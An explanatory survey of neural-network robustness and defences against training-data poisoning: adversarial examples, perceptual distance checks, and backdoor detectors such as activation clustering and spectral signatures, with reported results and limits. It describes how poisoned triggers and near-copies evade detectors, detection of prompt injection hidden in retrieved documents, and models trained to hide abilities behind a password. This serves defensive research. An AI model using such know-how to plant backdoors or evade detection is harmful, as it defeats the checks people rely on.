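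Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but not fully recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness to adversarial examples did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31, p = 0.099). So a developer who has reduced a network's excessive sensitivity can't assume that its excessive invariance has fallen by a similar amount.

Reducing one failure sometimes makes the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed as few pixels as they could to turn one digit into another, and asked 40 people to label the results. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. For 55 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it a new label.

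An undefended network gave the new label for 80% of the digits that people had relabelled. A network built to resist changes to a few pixels did so for only 38%, because its defence made it ignore such changes. For another network, a mathematical proof guaranteed correct answers on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the digit.

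The assumption fails because the size of a pixel change doesn't determine whether the digit stays the same. A small limit excludes some harmless changes that may still fool the network, while a limit large enough to include them also includes edits that turn a 3 into a 5. Any distance that rates some harmless change as larger than some harmful one has this problem.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every input would be closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Given one example of each digit, a program could then label any new digit image correctly by finding the nearest example. This is a strong argument against expecting a perfect check, but it doesn't rule out a useful one that sometimes makes mistakes.

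### Too many inputs for each concept

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they assign far too many inputs to each concept. They consider all the images to which a network gives a label such as "cat" with a probability above 0.9, and estimate in how many directions those images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06, because almost all the variation is in one direction.

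| Network | Values per image | Ratio for the network's images | Ratio for real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, small images | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust classifiers, small images | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed labels, so the researchers collected images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a description such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with simple descriptions. These images looked like noise. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave a similar ratio.

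If the images a network calls cats vary in almost every direction, they fill much of the space, and any photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them. In a simplified model of the small images, the average squared distance from a random point to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072. As this explanation predicts, the more robust networks had lower ratios. It would also explain both why a small change can make a network call a dog a cat and why pictures with nothing in common can receive the same label.

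The comparison with people is less direct than it appears, because photographs in a dataset stand in for everything people would call a cat, and people also recognise drawings of cats and cats seen through heavy rain. The sampling method also raises the networks' ratios. It starts from random noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the final image keeps most of the noise and so most of its dimensions. This could also explain part of the correlation the researchers found between a set's ratio and its distance from random images. But the finding that networks confidently label what looks like noise as a cat doesn't depend on these ratios.

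### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, show that a small pixel change can greatly change what people perceive, even when nobody has deliberately redrawn the object. They altered photographs by a Euclidean distance of up to 30, or about 20 of 255 levels per colour value if spread evenly. Neither random noise of that size nor alterations designed with an ordinary network changed which animal people saw.

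When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to design alterations of the same size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the alterations were designed to make people see a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine options. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, but the disruption was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

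These manipulated photographs don't break the two-sided bound if the model's embedding moves as far as people's judgement does. They show that a researcher can't set h to zero just because a pixel change is small, since only people's answers can establish how large the perceived change is.

People's answers about altered images depend on the question. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one photograph, without a time limit. They had designed one copy to make networks favour, say, "cat", and the other to make them favour "truck". They asked people to pick the more cat-like or the more truck-like copy. With changes of at most 2 of 255 levels, people's choices matched the design 52% of the time, a small but reliable effect across 389 people. A network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes matched the design 85.3% of the time. When people named the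 object in a single picture, they made few errors, even with changes of up to 16 levels.

Thurstone's model converts 52% to a difference of 0.05 and 85.3% to 1.05, about 21 times as large. The comparison is only rough, since people and networks have different amounts of noise and some participants may not have been paying attention. But it matters that the human figure isn't zero, because if h were zero, no finite b could satisfy the upper bound for a model that moved at all. With a tiny positive h, a large enough b exists, but it may make the uncertain range too wide for the check to be useful. A check meant to protect drivers could reasonably define h by asking people to name the sign ("Which sign is this?"), which would put h at or near zero for most of these changes.

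Researchers disagree about how much human and network perception have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone report that people could reliably anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues reply that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour and from the few answers available. When they controlled for these, agreement fell nearly to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' design addresses part of this objection, because both copies come from the same photograph and people give different answers about the same pair when asked different questions.

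People and networks can share some sensitivity yet draw different boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

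The average had to be 50%, because the two networks always give opposite answers and exactly one of them matches each choice. No network did clearly better than its rivals, which is more informative. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

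Even 81.3% is consistent with real differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes adjusting models to individual people, which improved accuracy by about 2%, and making pictures to steer a particular person's answers. A single value of h for a picture near a category boundary is therefore an average over people who see different things.

### Comparing distances in two spaces

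A paired check measures the distance between an input and its reference twice, once in a space matched to people's judgements and once in the model under inspection, and flags the input if the two distances disagree. For images, the first space could come from LPIPS or DreamSim. The model's distance alone isn't enough to identify a suspicious change, because a harmless change can also be large.

Suppose an engineer rescales the two distances to be about equal for typical harmless changes, and finds that the model's distance is nearly always between half and twice the people-matched distance. The reference is a photograph of a stop sign in daylight, and the distances below are invented for illustration.

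| New image | People-matched distance | Model's distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sign at dusk | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| The same sign at night | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| The daylight photograph with a faint pattern designed to fool the model | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 |

The harmless picture at dusk passes because both distances are moderate, while the manipulated picture fails because it moved 30 times as far in the model's embedding as in the people-matched one. A threshold on the model's distance alone that caught the manipulated picture would also flag the harmless picture at night.

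A ratio below 0.5 would indicate excessive invariance. For example, if someone altered the sign to show a speed limit, and the distances were 0.70 for people and 0.07 for the model, the ratio would be 0.1. The check also needs a minimum distance below which the ratio is not used. Otherwise, distances of 0.001 and 0.004 would raise an alarm even though both could be rounding errors.

This works only if the two spaces fail on different inputs. Feather and colleagues found some evidence that they would. How well other networks recognised a model's metamers was a good predictor of how well people recognised them, so many of a network's invariances seem to be specific to that network, and a second network could expose them. However, Veerabadran and colleagues point out that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs or training data. If the same faint pattern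 moved both embeddings equally far, the ratio would stay near 1 and the check would pass the image.

For text, the people-matched space is the weaker part. In Frias's audit, changing the dose hardly moved the embeddings, and the stronger models Frias tried did no better on new examples. If the language model under inspection is also insensitive to the dose, both distances are small and the check flags nothing. An engineer could instead use a distance conditioned on the question "What is the dose?", but would first have to test whether it matches people's answers.

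### When there is no original

A user who submits a photograph rarely supplies an untouched version for comparison, so the check can create a reference by altering the input in a way that should preserve its meaning. An early example is feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017. They reduced the number of colour levels in an image or smoothed neighbouring pixels, then compared the classifier's probabilities before and after the change.

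Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit", and gives a smoothed copy 0.92 and 0.08. The absolute differences add up to 0.06. If smoothing changes another image's probabilities from 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.20, the differences add up to 1.40, close to the maximum of 2. An adversarial change often depends on fine detail that smoothing removes, so a large sum is a reason to suspect manipulation.

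Feature squeezing measures distance only in the model's space. It assumes that smoothing makes no difference to people, instead of checking this with the people-matched distance. This is reasonable for mild smoothing of a large road sign but not for small print. The method also can't detect excessive invariance. If someone has redrawn a 3 as a 5 and the classifier still labels it "3", it will probably give the smoothed version the same label.

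Paraphrasing could play the same role for text that blurring plays for images, but it is more likely to change the meaning. Some of the chatbot's rephrasings in Casadio and colleagues' study did, so a large distance after paraphrasing may only mean that the paraphrase was inaccurate.

Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, use the embedding model itself to produce the second version of the input. They study SONAR, which turns a whole written or spoken sentence into a single embedding and can decode it back into words. Their detector checks whether repeated encoding and decoding give consistent results. They describe it as accurate and report that some of the embedding's dimensions are especially sensitive to disturbances and can indicate a decoding error.

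The detector's accuracy on decoding errors doesn't show how it would perform against deliberate manipulation. A consistency check also can't reveal a distinction that the encoder has lost. If "15 mg" and "75 mg" had the same embedding, the decoder would have to return the same text for both. Encoding that text again could give the same embedding, so the check could miss the changed dose. Comparing the decoded text with the original would reveal the error for at least one of the two doses.

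### The shape of a group of activations

Another approach compares a language model's activations on clean and manipulated prompts, without needing a reference for each prompt. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a user's request with a retrieved document, and in the manipulated prompts the document contained hidden instructions for a different task.

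The researchers represented each prompt as one point, the activation at its last token. They then used persistent homology to describe the shape of a group of points. This method joins any two points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the clusters merge at distances of 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. For points at 0, 4 and 8, the average is 4 because the points are more spread out.

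Manipulated prompts had higher average merging distances and fewer loops than clean ones. In Mistral 7B, a simple classifier used such summaries to tell clean from manipulated groups with perfect accuracy at all five layers in the main comparison. Fay and colleagues report a similar pattern in two models trained to hide their abilities unless a prompt contained a password.

The perfect score applies to groups of 4,096 prompts, but a filter has to judge one prompt at a time. Averaging over a large group can make a tiny difference obvious. If two kinds of prompt differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on some measurement, a single measurement identifies the kind correctly only 52% of the time, while the average of 4,096 independent measurements does so more than 99.9% of the time. The groups used for training and testing must also have shared many prompts, because the researchers filled the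 262,144 slots in 64 clean groups from a collection of about 62,000 prompts.

The study's simpler baseline, a linear classifier applied directly to individual activations, is more relevant to single prompts. It was right 99.5% of the time at the first layer and 100% at the other four. But the hidden tasks came from collections of harmful requests and similar tests, so the classifier may have detected their subject or wording. Showing that it detects manipulation would require clean prompts whose documents discuss the same subjects without giving the model instructions. The group method is closer to a check on a whole dataset, where thousands of examples are available.

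### Metrics with a guarantee

Many detectors that did well in their first tests later failed against attackers who knew about them. A paired check could fail in the same way, because the metric matched to human judgments is usually a neural network and can itself be too sensitive or too invariant. Defenders of the approach reply that a metric can come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image can't move its embedding far.

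In 2023 Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed a metric of this kind called LipSim. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, but built it only from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. For the embedding f,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖,

where the right-hand side is the Euclidean distance between the pixels. Suppose a reference lies 0.30 from one image and 0.50 from another. If someone alters the reference by a pixel distance of 0.05, each embedding distance changes by at most 0.05. The first is then at most 0.35 and the second at least 0.45, so the order is safe. Reversing it would take an alteration of more than 0.10.

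A certificate helps a paired check against excessive sensitivity because it prevents an attacker from hiding a large movement in the model's embedding behind an arbitrarily small pixel change. In the stop sign example, the faint pattern moved the model's embedding by 0.60. To keep the ratio at 2 or below, the attacker would need a people-matched distance of at least 0.30. A tiny pixel change might produce that distance under an uncertified metric, but under a certified one the pixel change must be at least 0.30, if all distances are in the same units.

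However, the certificate's bound is based on pixel change, while the check needs an upper bound based on perceived change. The two can differ greatly. In Gaziv and colleagues' photographs, alterations of the same pixel size left people's answers unchanged in one case and changed most of them in another. The certificate also provides no lower bound, so a metric that gave every image the same embedding would satisfy it.

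The certificate can allow a larger distance for a harmless edit than for one that changes the digit. Suppose turning 20 pixels from black to white changes a 3 into a 5. The pixel distance is √20, or about 4.5, so a certified metric can assign this edit at most 4.5. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.2 is harmless, but its pixel distance is √(784 × 0.04) = 5.6, so the metric can assign it up to 5.6. Training can still teach the metric to ignore brightness and respond to the digit's shape, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

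## Finding unusual training examples by their distance from the rest

A paired check compares an input with a trusted original, but a training set rarely comes with a clean copy. Anyone looking for poisoned examples therefore has to compare each example with the others. Several scores measure how far an example lies from the rest in a model's latent space.

A distance that matches human perception can be less useful for detecting backdoors than one that doesn't. A small yellow sticker on a stop sign would hardly move an embedding that tracked perceived change, but it may greatly change the activations of a model trained on poisoned photographs, because that model has learned that the sticker determines the label. The two best-known backdoor detectors therefore use the model trained on the suspect data.

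### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The simplest score is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose six examples have embeddings at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10.1 on a line, and the last two are near-copies that an attacker added. With k = 1, both copies score 0.1, the lowest in the set, because each is the other's nearest neighbour. With k = 2 they score 7 and 7.1, while no other example scores above 2. To expose a tight group of poisoned examples, k must be at least as large as the group.

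*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022 for recognising unfamiliar inputs to a classifier. This version rescales every embedding to length 1 and calculates the score for each example in a reference set. An engineer then sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those examples, such as 1%, score above it. If the engineer uses the suspect training set as its own reference, a 1% threshold flags about 100 of 10,000 examples, whether 500 of them are poisoned or none are. The score ranks examples by remoteness, but someone still has to decide how far down the list to look.

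### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others, so the same Euclidean distance can be ordinary in one direction and extraordinary in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the normal spread. For an embedding x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(9/9) = 1 and √(9/1) = 3, so the first point is typical and the second is unusual.

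With labelled data, the standard method estimates a separate mean for each label but one covariance matrix for all labels, and scores an example by its distance to the nearest mean. This assumes that each label's embeddings are normally distributed with the same spread. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many models violate this assumption. In one accurate image classifier, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more than such distributions allow, and the score largely followed the length. Images with short embeddings, which can include plain black ones, were not flagged as unusual.

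With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, this classifier accepted 58.2% of images from unfamiliar categories. A slightly less accurate classifier, whose embeddings fitted the assumption better, accepted 31.3%. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance improved detection consistently across 44 models, but even in the best result on this test, 18.4% of the unfamiliar images were accepted.

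### Clustering the activations for each label

Poisoned examples that share a trigger may form a group. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for that group directly. They reason that a poisoned model gives the label "speed limit" to two kinds of picture for different reasons. It recognises real speed limit signs by their own features, and poisoned pictures by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The activations should reflect the difference. The method has five steps:

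1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example.
3. Separate the examples by label, and reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions.
4. Divide each label into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
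5. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters from any data. One test compares the clusters' sizes. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15% of the examples with a given label, k-means usually split that label's examples 15 to 85, while it split those of clean labels between evenly and 30 to 70. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. The score ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned labels and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.

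The most reliable test was to retrain the model without the smaller cluster and see how the new model classified the removed examples. For handwritten digits, the new model labeled 90% to 98% of the poisoned examples as the digit they really showed.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a label's activations vary most. They too train a model on the suspect data and treat each label separately. They subtract the label's mean activation from every example and find the direction v of greatest variance. An example with activation R has the score

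((R − mean) · v)².

They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from the beginning.

The variance that poison adds determines whether this works. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a fraction e of the examples with one label, and the poison shifts their activations by a vector of length s. Along the direction of the shift, the clean examples centre on 0 and the poisoned ones on s, so the overall mean is es. The clean centre is es below the mean and the poisoned centre is (1 − e)s above it. The gap between the centres therefore adds

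(1 − e)(es)² + e((1 − e)s)² = e(1 − e)s²

to the variance in that direction.

Let the clean variance be 1 and s be 6. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along the shift, for a total of 2.71. If no other direction has a variance that high, v points roughly along the shift. The poisoned examples are then centred 5.7 from the overall mean and the clean ones only 0.3, so the scores separate them well. If 0.1% are poisoned, they add only 0.036, for a total of 1.036. Chance alone can produce a larger variance. With 5,000 clean examples in 64 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance would be about 1.24.

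In the second case the poisoned examples are just as far from the clean ones as before, but the test misses them because it measures along the wrong direction. It can detect a group whose size and shift together outweigh the natural variation within a label, but not a small group with a moderate shift, or poison that doesn't shift the activations at all. For 0.1% of the examples to add 1.71 to the variance, the shift would have to be about 41. The test also doesn't show whether the group it finds is poisoned, because a harmless subgroup of the same size and shift adds the same variance.

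Tran and colleagues prove that the direction of greatest variance separates the groups if the shift s and the poisoned fraction e satisfy s² ≥ 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With σ² = 1, this requires a shift of about 11 when 5% of the data is poisoned and 77 when 0.1% is. In practice, a shift of 6 can be enough.

The same calculation applies to the other two group-sensitive scores. K-means aims for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the centres. Splitting off the poisoned group reduces it by e(1 − e)s², while cutting normally distributed clean data in half reduces it by 2/π, or about 0.64. With s = 6 and 1% poison, splitting off the poisoned group gives a reduction of only 0.36, so k-means does better by cutting the clean examples in half. Mahalanobis distance separates the poisoned group less well when its mean and covariance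 are estimated from data that include the poison. With 5% poison, the standard deviation along the shift rises from 1 to 1.65, and the centre of the poisoned group scores 3.5 instead of 6.

### The results of 2018

Both detectors did very well in their first tests. The table gives the number of poisoned examples as a share of all examples with the attacker's target label or, for the spectral test, as a share of that label's 5,000 clean images.

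| Detector | Data | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Handwritten digits | 10% | 99.97% of examples in the right cluster |
| Clustering | Traffic signs | 15% and 33% | 100% in the right cluster |
| Clustering | Film reviews | 10% | 100% in the right cluster |
| Spectral | CIFAR-10 photographs | 5% | 77% to 100% of the poison removed |
| Spectral | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10% | 99% to 100% of the poison removed |

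CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs with ten labels. The triggers were small marks, some a single pixel. Before removal, the models assigned the attacker's label to 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the highest rate in the main comparison was 8.3%, close to the 8.0% for a network trained on clean data.

Neither method worked on the raw inputs. Clustering the pixels of the handwritten digits put only 58.6% of examples in the right cluster. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well.

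Both groups also tested whether natural variety within a label would hide the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues combined 7s, 8s and 9s under one label and still sorted 99.9% of examples correctly. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into "pets" and removed every poisoned car image from that label. Chen and colleagues suggest that training doesn't push a model to distinguish a 7 from an 8 if both have the same label. However, these tests cover only a few large subgroups, while most real collections contain many small ones.

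### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests on program code were less favourable. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that write short summaries of programs. Every trigger made the model produce the attacker's summary, even when only 1% of the training examples contained that trigger. They then applied the spectral test with 28 combinations of settings. The usual setting for code uses the ten directions of greatest variance instead of one, and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after they removed examples and retrained the model.

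| Trigger | Share poisoned | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code every time | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| The same code every time | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Randomly varied code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Code fitted to each program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Code fitted to each program | 10% | 39% | 14% |

At 1% poison, both the usual and the best settings stopped all three triggers. The number of directions mattered most. On average, the triggers still worked 98% of the time with one to three directions, but 11% of the time with ten or more. This fits the variance formula, because a small amount of poison adds little variance and its direction may rank well below the first. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions did slightly better on average, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

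No setting was best everywhere. Le and colleagues found the best ones by testing the known trigger after each removal, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the usual setting left two of the three triggers fully effective when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Using 50 directions stopped one of these half the time and didn't affect the other.

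Removing most of the poisoned examples may also do little to stop the attack. The share removed had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the defence worked. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset and the filter removes 90% of the poisoned examples, roughly 1% of the dataset is still poisoned, which was enough for every trigger in this study to work.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied the spectral test to poisoned examples without an explicit trigger. The test's best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, was 0.34 out of a possible 1. That was with 20% of the data poisoned, although real attacks can succeed with less than 3%.

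Detection at low poisoning rates was much better on medical images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) poisoned 1% of a collection of chest X-rays. Clustering caught 99.6% of the poisoned images, and the spectral test had an AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. The contrast with code suggests that the poisoning rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a detector will work, since 1% is enough if the trigger moves the activations far enough.

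### Labels that disagree with their neighbours' labels

Distance from other examples can't reveal an example whose only fault is its label. If an attacker relabels the aspirin instruction as "withholds the drug", its distance to its tenth nearest neighbour stays small, but almost all its neighbours have the label "gives the drug". A check on neighbours' labels finds each example's k nearest neighbours across the whole collection and flags the example if most of them have a different label.

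The two checks can give opposite answers, as in these invented figures for k = 10:

| Training example | Distance to tenth neighbour | Neighbours with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin instruction with a false label | 0.05 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct note on treating a snakebite | 0.60 | 3 of 10 |
| Ordinary instruction with a correct label | 0.05 | 0 of 10 |

A check for remoteness flags only the snakebite note, which is valid. A check on neighbours' labels flags only the false label.

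This check can also work against the attack in which someone alters a correctly labelled image until its embedding lies near a target with another label, because the altered image's label differs from those of the target's other neighbours. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists one such defence, deep k-NN. The retraining test for clusters applies a similar idea to a whole group. It checks whether a model trained on the other examples would give the group the same label.

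An attacker can defeat the check by adding many near-copies of an example, all with the same false label. With 50 copies, each copy's ten nearest neighbours are other copies, so all the labels agree. With k = 100, at most 49 of the neighbours can be copies, so the true label regains the majority, but small valid groups are then outvoted too. The check also doesn't catch poisoned examples whose labels match those of their neighbours.

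This check depends on an example's nearest neighbours in the embedding being similar to it in meaning. Sentence embeddings often place an instruction close to its negation. A correctly labelled example, such as "The patient must not take aspirin before surgery" with the label "withholds the drug", could therefore have mostly neighbours labelled "gives the drug" and be flagged by mistake. The distances only have to rank examples in the right order, so they don't have to be proportional to perceived change in meaning.

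### Can data alone reveal a backdoor?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that appears in some training examples with a particular label and changes the model's answer when added to a new input. Many natural patterns that no attacker planted also fit this description. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer".

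They also created the reverse case by pasting computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and leaving the correct labels in place. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. If an attacker and a photographer who likes hats produced identical collections of cats in hats, a detector that uses only the data would have to give the same result for both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

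Measurements in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) fit this argument. The paper searched normally trained models for patterns that act as backdoors, and applied activation clustering to sets of images with and without those patterns. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with the patterns.

The argument is sound, but it covers only detection from the data alone. A defender may know who supplied each example, or may have a small set of trusted ones. People also know, without consulting the training set, that a sticker shouldn't change which sign a photograph shows. The owner of a model may also want to find harmful natural patterns, in which case it doesn't matter where a pattern came from.

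Each detector can fail when its assumption is false. Clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in latent space, which isn't necessarily true.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any property an input either has or lacks, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the average output for inputs with the feature, from models whose training data included k other examples with it. The output here measures how strongly a model favours the label given in the dataset. The feature's strength at k is

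g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. They assume that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in the same number of examples.

In support, they point out that a backdoor works only if g is low without poisoned examples and high with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. They add that any feature stronger than the attacker's backdoor would itself make a more effective one.

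To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 small models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually each on a random half of the images. From these models they estimated how much each training image affects the output for every other image. They then used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check whether the trigger's estimated strength singled out those images. It did in seven of the eight settings, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.999.

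In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.609. Half of that attacker's images were enough for the full effect, so adding one more changed nothing and the trigger's strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained each model on 30% of the images instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. The need for this change reveals a gap in their argument, because although the output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned images, a defender who doesn't know the attack doesn't know at which number to measure.

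A real detector also has to work without being told which images are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues' version searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, and its AUROC ranged from 0.744 to 0.955. They removed the highest-scoring images (10% of the collection in most settings), retrained the model, and compared the results with those of older detectors. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for four of the settings. Without a backdoor, this accuracy would be about 86%.

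| Attack | No defence | Clustering | Spectral | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 85.1 |
| False labels, 5% poison | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 83.1 |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poison | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 84.8 |

Clustering and the spectral test had been almost perfect in 2018, but they did little against these attacks with false labels, though the spectral test did well when the labels were correct. The researchers wrote their own version of the spectral test, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

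The new detector was the most consistent across all eight settings, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method based on how examples affect the model's behaviour did at least as well in six settings, so the results don't show that the strongest-feature assumption is better than every alternative. The approach also requires training 100,000 models, so it is only practical for small ones. And because every dataset has a strongest feature, the detector will always find something to remove, even from clean data.

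### False alarms on rare but valid examples

Every score in this section measures how unusual an example is, so rare but valid examples are likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a filter flags examples that are far from their kth nearest neighbour, and a collection of 10,000 medical instructions contains eight poisoned near-copies and eight valid instructions in a regional dialect. Each group is tight and far from everything else. If k is 7 or less, every example in the two groups has its kth neighbour inside its own group, so the filter flags neither group. It flags both if k is 8 or more, so no value of k separates the poisoned examples from the valid dialect ones.

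Spectral signatures have the same problem with larger groups. If 5% of a label's texts are in a dialect that shifts their activations by 6, the dialect adds 1.71 to the variance, just as poison would. We don't know how often this happens, because none of the experiments described here tested dialects. It depends on the model, since one that learned to predict labels without using the dialect might hardly represent it, as with the combined 7s and 8s, while a general sentence embedding might represent it strongly.

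Rainey and colleagues measured false alarms on valid but unfamiliar radar images. They trained classifiers to recognise vehicles in simulated images with heavy artificial noise, then tested them on the same kind of image without the noise. They used the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold that 1% of the training images exceeded. The table gives results for two of the classifiers.

| Test images | Classifier | Flagged | Flagged images classified correctly | Others classified correctly |
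|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | A | 66% | 98% | 99% |
| Simulated, without noise | B | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| Real radar | A | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Real radar | B | 30% | 69% | 85% |

On the simulated images, the classifiers did well on most of the flagged images, and classifier B was more accurate on them than on the rest. On real radar images, the score was somewhat informative, since both classifiers made more mistakes on flagged images, but they still classified more than half of those images correctly. The flagged images were new inputs, not training data, but an engineer who used the same filter to clean a larger training set would throw away many images that could have helped the model.

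The backdoor detectors can also raise false alarms on clean data. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the spectral test flagged about 10% of the examples when none was poisoned. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, clustering raised no false alarms on 4,708 clean chest X-rays in any of five training runs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, only some runs produced false alarms, and the study doesn't explain why. A single test on clean data can therefore be misleading.

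The original spectral procedure removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every label, whether or not it has found anything suspicious. With 250 poisoned images under one of CIFAR-10's ten labels, it removes 375 images from each label, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the original collection.

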